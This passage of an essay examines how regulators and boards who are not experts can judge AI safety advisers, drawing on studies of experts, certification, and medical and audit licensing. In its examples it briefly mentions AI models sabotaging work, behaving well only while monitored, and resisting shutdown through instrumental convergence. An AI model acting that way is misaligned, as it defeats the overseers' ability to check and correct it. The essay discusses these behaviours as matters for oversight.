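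Training may help. A later national survey, CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), found that judges with more extensive training in forensic science reported excluding more evidence. On average, judges still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than laypeople and lawyers did. The survey cannot show that training led judges to exclude more evidence, since those who already took screening seriously may have sought more training.

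A board could easily repeat the judges' mistake. Suppose it asks every adviser for the error rate of the company's monitoring, and one answers "2%". That might mean the monitor missed 2% of the sabotage that testers staged, or that 2% of its alarms were false. Neither number measures how often the monitor would miss sabotage of a kind that nobody thought to stage. A director who doesn't know to ask which error rate the adviser means learns little from the answer.

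### Writing, now that AI can produce it

Careful writing used to be a reasonable sign of ability because it took effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal is informative when it is easier for able people to produce than for others, so that only able people find it worthwhile. Language models have removed most of the effort of writing carefully.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. It used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models spread, an increase of one standard deviation in this score improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on bids of between $30 and $250. Tailoring a proposal reflected effort, which predicted whether the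 worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the people they hired would finish.

Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, which suggests that the least able candidates gain when a signal fails.

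The same website introduced a tool in April 2023 that wrote a cover letter at a click, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5 million cover letters from around that time in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. The weakest writers improved the most. Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, but the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51%, and the correlation with getting a job offer fell by 79%. A good letter therefore counted for less even when the applicant had written it without the tool.

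Employers turned to workers' past reviews instead, and the correlation between review scores and replies rose by 5%. Reviews were a poor substitute if Galdin and Silbert's estimates are right, because reputation on the site and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability in their model. Relying on reviews also favours established workers over newcomers. A regulator that responds to AI-written applications by hiring only familiar names would risk both misjudging ability and shutting out newcomers.

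Researchers disagree about how much AI helps individual applicants. Cui and colleagues found that the tool brought more replies, but the result was only marginally significant and the effect faded after two months. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI mostly improved the standardised parts of letters, which influenced recruiters less than the other parts, and did not lead to more interviews. Both studies still found that letters became less informative.

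Freelance coding is very different from advising a regulator on catastrophic risk, and nobody would appoint a chief evaluator on the basis of a cover letter. But much of what an overseer sees from advisers is written, including tenders, policy memos and comments on a company's risk report, and today's models write far better than those of 2023. A memo's contents can still be useful, but the memo is weak evidence that its sender could have written it.

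### Ten experts who agree

Recommendations are harder to produce than prose, and agreement among many experts seems even more convincing. But if ten experts tell a regulator that a company's monitoring is sound, the tenth opinion may add a great deal or nothing, depending on how that expert reached it, as Goldman showed using probability theory.

Start with one expert, X. The strength of X's endorsement is the chance that X would give it if the claim were true, divided by the chance that X would give it if the claim were false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. When a second expert, Y, also endorses the claim, the ratio becomes:

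combined ratio = [P(X endorses, if true) / P(X endorses, if false)] × [P(Y endorses after X does, if true) / P(Y endorses after X does, if false)]

If Y always copies X, both chances in the second bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, because the ratio of the two chances is still 1.

Endorsements are much stronger evidence when the endorsers investigated separately. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a claim is true, and each expert working alone would endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Ten endorsements from experts who investigated separately raise them to more than a million to one. If nine of the ten just repeat the first, the probability stays at 80%.

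Real experts usually fall somewhere between judging independently and copying one another. Suppose the other nine each read the first expert's conclusion, do a little checking of their own, and then agree 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. Each agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.125, so if all nine agree, the regulator ends up at about 11.5 to 1, or 92%. Two experts who agreed after working separately would have given 16 to 1, or 94%.

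The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence to the contrary may treat experts as independent and simply count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, even if they have never influenced each other directly. His reply fits AI safety well because the field is small, its members read the same papers, and outside reviewers may all work from documents that a company chose to give them. The company could then obtain several favourable reviews of one risk report without anyone looking at the underlying transcripts.

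According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion adds something if that expert has separate evidence, such as the results of a different experiment. It also adds something if the second expert has critically examined the first one's reasons, considered objections the first had missed, and found that those objections failed. An overseer who doesn't understand the science can still ask, "What did you look at that the others didn't?" and "What would have made you disagree?" If the other experts have no good answer, the overseer has roughly one opinion, however many of them agree.

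### Whether experts know who is good

An expert's general reputation is a different kind of endorsement, in which colleagues judge the person rather than a claim. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether such judgements predict accuracy, using six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants briefly described their backgrounds, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their subject. They then answered the questions, discussed the answers in all but a few cases, and answered again.

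The table shows correlations for each workshop, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The last two columns reverse the original signs, so a positive number means higher-rated experts were more accurate.

| Workshop | Peer rating and years of experience | Peer rating and accuracy, before discussion | Peer rating and accuracy, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
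| Biosecurity | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Peers consistently gave higher ratings to people with more experience. None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to performance. That is fair advice, but the table does not show that status is worthless. Nine of the 12 correlations with accuracy are positive, and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to rule out a modest link. The results do count against relying only on the most respected person. In five of the six workshops, the average of the group's answers after discussion was at least about as accurate as the answers of its top-rated member.

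The participants' ratings of themselves closely matched their peers' ratings of them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94. This was true even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only about a minute of introduction from each other. Peers in those workshops had little to base their ratings on except the impression the speaker had just given them. A recommendation from someone who once shared a conference panel with an adviser may have no better basis.

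A later study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found similar results among 76 people who knew about the Great Barrier Reef. Academic title, type of employer, age and previous experience giving expert advice on the reef made no clear difference to their accuracy. Fifty-five of them had given such advice. Those who had published at least one paper or technical report did seem better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. An adviser's own research may therefore be better evidence than a list of earlier advisory posts, though one study of estimates about a reef is a weak basis for a general rule.

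### What a certificate adds

Goldman treats degrees and professional certificates as endorsements too. Examiners confirm that someone has mastered the methods and knows the facts that they consider fundamental. A certificate's value therefore depends on the examiners' own expertise. As a case where that expertise was in doubt, he cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had far less real expertise than their many credentials implied.

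Two well-known AI certificates come from professional associations. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one in AI governance, which covers the basics of how AI works, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how organisations should manage its development and use. ISACA, an association for information-systems auditors, offers one in AI audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. It covers governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit techniques. Both rely on multiple-choice exams, and candidates can study from a published outline. Neither is a state licence that people need to do the work.

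Exams of this kind can show that someone knows which law applies to a hiring algorithm or what an audit file should contain. Companies need people who know these things, but a candidate can pass without ever building a test of a frontier model or reading a transcript from one. On Collins's scale, the exams test primary source knowledge at most, and someone performing expertise may already have that.

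How much a certificate should raise an overseer's confidence in someone who will judge frontier safety claims depends on how many applicants are competent and how many of the others also hold one. Suppose that 20% of a hypothetical 1,000 applicants are competent, and that 90% of the competent applicants and 45% of the rest hold a certificate. Then 180 of the 540 certificate holders are competent, so holding a certificate raises the probability that an applicant is competent from 20% to about 33%.

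| | Hold the certificate | Do not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not competent | 360 | 440 | 800 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Of the 540 certificate holders, 180 are competent. That one in three rate is better than the one in five rate among all applicants, but most holders still can't do the job. The share of competent people who hold the certificate is 90%, and the overseer may have mistaken this for the share of holders who are competent.

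In this example the certificate is more useful for ruling people out. Only 20 of the 460 applicants without one, or about 4%, are competent. The regulator could use it to shorten the list and then test whoever remains, but it would lose the 20 competent people without certificates. In a young field, those might include researchers who were too busy running evaluations to take the exam.

A harder exam would help a lot. If only 10% of the incompetent applicants could pass it, a certificate holder's chance of being competent would rise to 69%. Making the existing certificate compulsory could have the opposite effect, because everyone who wanted the job would have a reason to take a preparation course. If 90% of the incompetent applicants then got the certificate, a holder's chance of being competent would fall back to one in five, and the certificate would be useless to the regulator. A second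 certificate with much the same syllabus would add little, just as a ninth expert adds little after reading the first one's report.

### Who pays the expert

Outsiders can often trace an expert's funding more easily than they can judge the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 review of published studies on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap gives readers a reason to examine the company-funded studies more closely. It does not prove that the companies' researchers distorted anything, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs.

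Disclosure rules help only with interests that somebody thinks to declare. An adviser can truthfully report owning no shares in a company while hoping that it will offer her a job. Goldman worried more about biases that a whole field shares, because the novice then has no unbiased expert to ask. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. This could bias AI safety advice in both directions, because companies benefit when a model looks safe, while groups that raise money to study AI risk may benefit when it looks dangerous. An overseer who consults both will at least get advice with different biases.

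### A record of being right

Goldman thought that past performance might be the novice's best evidence. He points out that a novice who could not judge an expert's answer when it was given may be able to judge it later, because an answer can become easier to check with time. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on the day will know. A person who gets many such predictions right must have some knowledge that the rest of us lack, even if we never learn what it is.

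Likewise, someone who can't fix an air conditioner can still see that it works after an engineer repairs it. Goldman adds that success is more convincing when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely, as when a doctor picks an effective drug out of thousands.

Goldman uses "track record" more strictly than usual, to mean a record of correct answers. When Burgman and colleagues found that track records were a poor guide, they meant publications and experience, which show that someone has been active in a field. A biography that says an adviser "has worked on AI risk for ten years and briefed three governments" doesn't show whether any of the adviser's answers were correct.

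Advisers can also manipulate their records of correct answers by making vague predictions, publicising the hits and letting people forget the misses. Luck produces impressive records too. If 64 advisers each guess the answers to six yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all six right, and boards will hear about that adviser's record but not the others'. The usual protection is to record predictions in advance and score all of them.

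Catastrophic risk is a particularly bad subject for track records. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe happens, the first adviser had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second had given it 90%, so the year's evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1. It would take many such years to tell the two apart, and the models would have changed in the meantime. Smaller questions are more useful because they can be answered sooner. Examples include whether outside testers will find a way round a safeguard within three months, whether the next model will still fail a given test, and whether a fix the adviser recommended stopped a problem from coming back.

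Goldman argues that if even a few experts have verified track records, a novice can reasonably place more trust in the people they train and the colleagues they vouch for. He cautions that some experts teach badly and some pass weak students. An overseer who receives a glowing reference can therefore ask what the referee has been right about, and whether the referee has ever declined to recommend anyone.

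## Who gets to say who is an AI safety expert

References, certificates and expert questioning all depend on somebody who already counts as an expert. In medicine, an overseer can find such people through a licensing body, but AI safety has none, and the groups that work on it disagree about which of them understand it. If a regulator lets one group examine candidates, people from the other groups may keep failing for reasons that have little to do with competence.

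### How scientists draw boundaries

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that all sciences share and everything else lacks. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists separate science from non-science in practice. He called this boundary work. When scientists describe their work to the public, they choose characteristics that place their rivals outside science.

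John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more money and more university teaching for Victorian science. The Church stood in his way because it had power over education, and clergymen credited the nation's prayers when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid. Engineers were an obstacle too, since many people thought that steam engines and telegraphs owed nothing to scientific research. Tyndall answered the Church by describing science as useful and based on observation, and he encouraged an experiment that would compare a hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for it. He distinguished science from engineering by describing it as theoretical and pursued for its own sake. Tyndall emphasised whichever side of science helped him at the time, but Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical.

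In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists drew the boundary of science to exclude phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their leading local advocate, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a scientist. He held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton also challenged him to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that anatomists could not judge it fairly because most had already expressed contempt for it. The university refused him a professorship, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section for phrenology.

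Combe was wrong about phrenology, but he had a point that his judges would have lost authority if he had won. Boundary work can therefore serve the interests of the people doing it and still exclude those who should be excluded.

Gieryn's third case comes from 1982, when the Reagan administration feared that open research was helping the Soviet military. The Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an engineering conference. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that universities do basic research, which contributes very little to the leaking of technology to the Soviets, so the government should not restrict it. Elsewhere in its report, the panel reminded legislators that American technology, including military technology, depends on basic research.

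Gieryn identified three uses of boundary work in these cases: claiming territory that others hold, expelling rivals, and protecting a profession's autonomy. He expected the same behaviour between specialties within science.

AI safety has plenty of disputes over who counts as an expert. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort the views of people who doubt the dangers of AI by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They allow that some sceptics are informed and careful, but still file the arguments under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". From the other side, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, called effective altruism an ideology that was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much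 work on AI risk. A company would be protecting its autonomy if it told a regulator that only people who train frontier models can interpret the test results. The company might also be partly right, and the regulator would have to find out how much of the claim is true.

### Expertise as a network

Gieryn's cases are about who may claim to be an expert. The sociologist Gil Eyal argued in 2013 that this leaves out the question of what it takes to get an expert task done. He thought it took a network of people, tools, concepts and institutions, and his main example was the rise in autism diagnoses. Bernard Rimland, a psychologist with an autistic son, collected checklists that parents had filled in about their children. Parents learned to carry out therapy at home. As American institutions for intellectually disabled children emptied, special schools and early-treatment programmes replaced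 them. In Eyal's account, the ability to recognise and treat autism came from all these arrangements together and belonged to no single profession.

To test whether a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks, a good evaluator likewise needs access to the model with its safeguards off, a simulated network, enough computing power and staff to read the transcripts. An evaluator who excelled at an AI company may lose most of this on joining a regulator. METR's reviewers had a similar problem when they had to judge Anthropic's claims about misalignment from the company's own report. So a regulator that hires an evaluator also has to ask what she needs to do the job and whether it can supply it. Eyal's account is less useful for choosing between two candidates who would have the same tools and colleagues, because they may still differ greatly in judgement.

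### What each group says the others lack

Many machine-learning researchers, who build and study AI systems, distrust claims about systems that do not exist yet. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they found implausible in short readings about AI. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and another said they found no evidence, only the usual drama. Alignment researchers, who study how to make very capable systems pursue the aims their developers intend, reply that tests of today's systems cannot settle how systems with much greater capabilities will behave. They add that building models does not make someone a safety expert, just as a software developer is not necessarily a security expert.

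AI ethics scholars study harms such as bias, surveillance and the unequal effects of automated decisions. They say that alignment researchers pay too little attention to whose values a system serves and to people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call one version of this complaint the "distraction argument", the claim that speculative catastrophes draw money and talent away from present harms. Engineers answer with the "scoping argument", the claim that demands for justice or inclusion often don't specify what to change in a model.

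Safety engineers come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance is not enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes their case against mainstream AI research. If a model passes 99.9% of its tests, Navaie argues, the 0.1% it failed are more informative, because a safety claim has to rule out those cases. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose that number for AI, since nobody has the accident statistics or the well-defined failure modes to support it.

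Security specialists assume an intelligent opponent. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that they begin with a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They usually complain that other testers measure how a system behaves when nobody is trying to break it. Governance professionals, who work on laws, standards and company procedures, say that technical people overlook the organisation around the model. Technical people say that governance professionals can't tell whether a test was any good.

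If a company stated that automated monitoring keeps the risk of sabotage by its own models low, these groups would start from different places when examining that claim.

| Group | A question its members might ask |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How well did the monitor do on ordinary tasks that nobody had designed to fool it? |
| Alignment researchers | Could the model tell when the monitor was running and behave well only then? |
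| AI ethics scholars | Who would suffer if the monitor failed, and did anyone ask them? |
| Safety engineers | What did the monitor miss, and what else would catch it? |
| Security specialists | How would someone who knows how the monitor works get past it? |
| Governance professionals | Who receives an alarm, and can that person stop the model? |

A good adviser might ask any of these questions, but an examiner from one group could easily mark a candidate down for starting with another group's question.

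### What Field's survey measured

Field's survey is the best-known attempt to measure how much AI experts know about alignment research. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Of these, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

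One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a system that is trying to prove theorems and one that is trying to sell shoes both do better if nobody switches them off, so each has a reason to avoid it. Another was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. In one proposed method, two copies of a model debate an answer while a less knowledgeable human decides who won. (A board listening to rival experts is in much the same position as the human.)

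The table shows how many people had never heard of each term or had only heard of it. The first four terms come from reviews of alignment research and the last three from machine-learning courses.

| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
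| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. In total, 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term.

Field concludes that many AI experts lack basic knowledge of safety and that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. His data give this some support. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that statement, so an expert who has never heard of it may have missed an important objection.

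But the first of those groups had only about 26 people, and the survey cannot show that reading the literature changed anyone's mind, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about alignment. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random, and asked for their opinions again, which barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, since each person read only one passage and only 87 people got that far.

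Another possibility is that the survey measured familiarity with one school's vocabulary. Empirical risk minimisation is the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Almost everyone who trains models does this in some form, yet 43% of these experts did not know the term. Some may likewise have understood instrumental convergence without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although agreement doesn't prove that they understood the argument. Field's questions could not have detected safety knowledge that respondents had learned under other names, so an engineer who had certified aircraft for 20 years might have scored zero on all four alignment terms.

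The survey is reasonable evidence that someone can have a distinguished career in machine learning without being at all familiar with alignment research. An overseer should therefore check whether a famous researcher has read the arguments before relying on the researcher's opinion of them. The survey is much weaker evidence about who can judge a safety claim, because no respondent had to judge one. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and someone faking expertise could learn all four alignment definitions in an afternoon.

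### How a community makes its own experts

The people who do know these terms often learned them in the same places. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical path. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about AI and the future of humanity, and then takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads research that other members post on the forums.

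In their ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities both produce knowledge and recruit people. Funding helped the community grow quickly, including grants in 2022 from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

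All four activities can also supply a candidate with references, such as a popular forum post, a prize, a good forecasting record and a recommendation from a well-known researcher. If the people behind these all read and fund one another, they are weaker evidence than four independent endorsements. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers worried about existential risk built this system outside academia, and that many academics are suspicious of it. One selective way into it is MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

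None of this makes the community's members wrong or incompetent. The gravitational-wave physicists whom Collins studied also trained and recommended one another, and they knew far more about their subject than anyone outside. The central worry also predates the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that machines would come closer to dominance as they became more capable. Judging that warning requires examining the argument and the evidence, regardless of who funds the people who now repeat it.

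The ethnographers also have a position in the dispute. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, their paper appeared in a special issue that also set out to debunk robot rights and questioned the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence. An overseer can use their account of how people enter the field without sharing their opinion of the field.

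### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the two best-known camps are. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and checked who had written together. About 83% of co-author links were between people in the same camp. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, so most of the contact could be lost if a few people left.

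However, Roytburg and Miller assigned papers to camps by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, so their method, like Field's, partly measures who uses which words. By the same count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also left out papers that had not appeared at a conference, although much safety research comes out first on forums and company websites. The split in co-authorship is real, but it doesn't show that most researchers are ignorant of the other side's work.

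Harding and Kirk-Giannini would remove the boundary. In their view, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety research, whether the harm is biased hiring or a terrorist attack. They point out that the boundary affects whom the public regards as an expert and who gets invited to political discussions. That is a good reason for a government to hear from both camps when it decides which harms matter, but it does not mean that either camp can assess the other's technical claims. For example, a scholar of biased hiring may not know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities.

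Sometimes the groups disagree about what counts as evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Most agreed that studies of real people are valuable, but they disagreed about which kinds produce valid evidence. Technical researchers valued such studies less than others did and worked across disciplines less often. Suppose a company claims that its model does not manipulate users. A technical examiner might accept a low score on a benchmark, while a social scientist might want to know what happened to people who talked to the model for a month. Each examiner could fail candidates the other would pass, even if neither is wrong about the model.

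Shared research norms might narrow such disagreements. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring guide, for documenting and checking safety research. In a pilot, he looked for several good practices in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external testing of its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. Even so, the result gives overseers a reason to ask any adviser who cites research whether anyone else has checked it.

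Navaie says his proposed code would make research easier to audit but would not certify any system as safe. He also does some boundary work by separating alignment from mainstream AI research, which he says tolerates low failure rates if the average is good. This separation gives safety engineers' standards a larger role.

### Choosing examiners who disagree

Combe's complaint about hostile judges applies to any regulator that asks a single group to assess outsiders. One remedy is to appoint examiners from groups that disagree, chosen to suit the claim under review. For the claim about monitoring, a regulator might pick an alignment researcher, a security specialist and a machine-learning researcher who doubts that models will try to sabotage anything. For a claim about how a model affects vulnerable users, an ethics scholar or a social scientist would be more useful than a second security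 specialist.

Each candidate would then argue the case of a group they do not belong to, and an examiner from that group would mark it. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested a similar exercise for political opponents in 2011 and called it the ideological Turing test. A candidate who regards instrumental convergence as science fiction should still be able to explain why a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off. A candidate from the alignment community should be able to explain why a machine-learning researcher might distrust a result from one contrived scenario. Examiners should take the same test before marking anyone, since a person who can only caricature the other side is unlikely to judge its members fairly.

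Using examiners from different schools of thought makes it harder for one school to reject candidates just for belonging to another. It also makes it harder to fake expertise, because many people who do so have learned only one school's vocabulary. A high opinion shared by examiners who agree on little else is stronger evidence than praise from two close colleagues. When the examiners disagree about a candidate, the regulator can ask each to explain their mark. They may disagree about a fact, which somebody can check, or about which harms matter most, which is for the regulator or the legislature to decide.

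The regulator would still have to choose which groups to include, and that is boundary work too. If a regulator in 1820 had appointed one anatomist and one phrenologist, it would probably have got a tied vote and given phrenology more respectability than it deserved. Rival groups can also share a blind spot, for instance because they all depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. The exercise has the same limits as an expert's questioning. It has to be done aloud, and a candidate who does well may still be unable to run a test.

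When the measurements in Hamilton's experiment went against him, Combe fell back on calling phrenology "estimative". To guard against this kind of shift, the regulator can also have every examiner write down, before anyone looks at the evidence for a safety claim, what result would change their mind. It can then compare those notes with what the examiners say after seeing the results.

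## How earlier professions tested competence

American states faced a similar problem a century ago, when rival schools of medicine each wanted a say in who could practise. Accountants, fingerprint examiners and software engineers later argued about who among them was competent and how to tell. Their experience can help governments decide whether to license the people who judge frontier AI.

### How occupations win control of their work

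The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in a 1988 book that professions compete for control, which he called jurisdiction, over problems that expertise can solve. A new technology can weaken one profession's hold on its work or create work that nobody yet controls. One profession may then take over from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or two may divide the work, as lawyers and accountants did. According to a review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, Abbott thought abstract knowledge set professions apart. Many occupations defend their existing work, but this knowledge lets a profession claim new kinds of problems too.

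Judging frontier AI is new work of this sort. An accountancy firm can describe it as auditing, a security firm as penetration testing, and an aviation engineer as safety assessment. Each description is partly right, and each would put a different profession in charge. Abbott's theory helps predict that these professions will compete, but the reviewer points out that it can't predict which will win, because it has many interacting variables and no way to weight them.

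A group can win control of a profession without being competent, because the legislators and customers who grant control can rarely check the work. In New York around 1910, homeopaths, osteopaths and "eclectics" (who relied heavily on plant remedies) made up a negligible share of doctors but held a majority on the state examining board. They had persuaded legislators to give them those seats through the kind of boundary work that Gieryn described. Their success with legislators was not evidence that their patients recovered. Control can also hide incompetence, since a profession that sets its own exams has a lot of influence over what counts as a mistake.

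### Medicine and the Flexner report

In the early 1900s, American doctors needed a licence from a state board, which usually set a written exam. The American Medical Association (1909) sorted medical colleges by the share of their graduates who failed: under 10%, 10 to 20%, or more than 20%. It believed that publishing the results each year made colleges more careful about whom they graduated.

Ranking medical schools by their exam results was only as reliable as the exams. Abraham Flexner, an educator whom the Carnegie Foundation sent to inspect the medical schools of the United States and Canada, noticed that the worst school in Chicago had the city's best exam record in 1906. The school had no entrance requirement, no laboratory teaching and no connection with a hospital. Boards reused their questions so often that publishers sold books of them with answers, and a student could memorise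 one and pass without being able to treat a patient. The army set a harder and somewhat more practical exam for doctors who already had degrees. Between 1888 and 1909, 72% of its 1,512 candidates failed, even though very few came from the worst schools.

Flexner wanted the states to examine candidates on real cases, but in his 1910 report he judged schools instead of doctors. He looked at their entrance standards, laboratories, access to patients and income. One osteopathic college in Des Moines had put up signs for laboratories that didn't exist. At the Chicago Polyclinic, which taught qualified doctors, a first-year student from a night school was standing in for the professor of microscopy. Flexner could see that a laboratory was missing even though he had no medical training. Similarly, an overseer without technical training can find out whether an AI evaluator has the tools and staff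 that the work requires.

About half of American medical schools closed in the early twentieth century. The closures began before Flexner's report, but his assessments and those of the American Medical Association influenced which schools closed. The association had an interest in reducing competition, and its ratings show signs of that interest, though Flexner's recommendations do not.

The closures probably saved lives. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares American counties by their distance from closing schools, how many graduates those schools had produced and when they closed. Closures within 300 miles left a county with 4% fewer doctors per person, even after other doctors had moved in or put off retiring. Infant mortality nevertheless fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%, probably because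 some of the missing doctors would have done more harm than good. The estimates can't show which of Flexner's criteria mattered, or how many good doctors the closures prevented from training.

The closures also seriously harmed Black Americans. Flexner inspected seven Black medical schools and thought only two, Howard and Meharry, were worth developing. He expected Black doctors to treat only Black patients and wanted their training to stress hygiene over surgery. The other five schools had closed by 1923. *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the five could have trained between 27,773 and 35,315 more doctors by 2019.

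That projection depends on generous assumptions. The closed schools had averaged between about three and 11 graduates a year, and the model assumes each would have grown steadily to 100. Enrolment at Black medical schools had also begun to fall by 1906, after medical colleges started to require a high school diploma, so Flexner's report was not the only cause. But even if only the two schools still open in 1912 had survived and grown, the same method gives more than 10,000 extra doctors. A standard that looks neutral can exclude people who never had a fair chance to meet it, and a fall in average mortality does not show that their communities benefited.

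Medicine had advantages that frontier AI lacks. Illness and death were common enough for researchers to measure the effect of the medical school closures, and a doctor's knowledge of anatomy lasted a whole career. But one of Flexner's proposals would work just as well for AI. He wanted every medical sect to take the same exam, with disputed treatments left out, because every sect had to diagnose patients before treating them. AI evaluators who disagree about the long-term danger could likewise all examine the same transcripts and say what went wrong in them.

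### Auditors and their inspectors

Enron, one of the largest American companies, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt in outside partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from it. Andersen had approved Enron's accounts even though it employed licensed accountants and had its work periodically reviewed by other large firms, as was normal in the profession.

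The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies disclose whether their audit committees included a financial expert. It also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, mainly ones that look risky, and check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion. If not, they record what the PCAOB calls a Part I.A deficiency.

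The 2025 results came out in August 2026. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms, from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The first four firms are known as the Big Four.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
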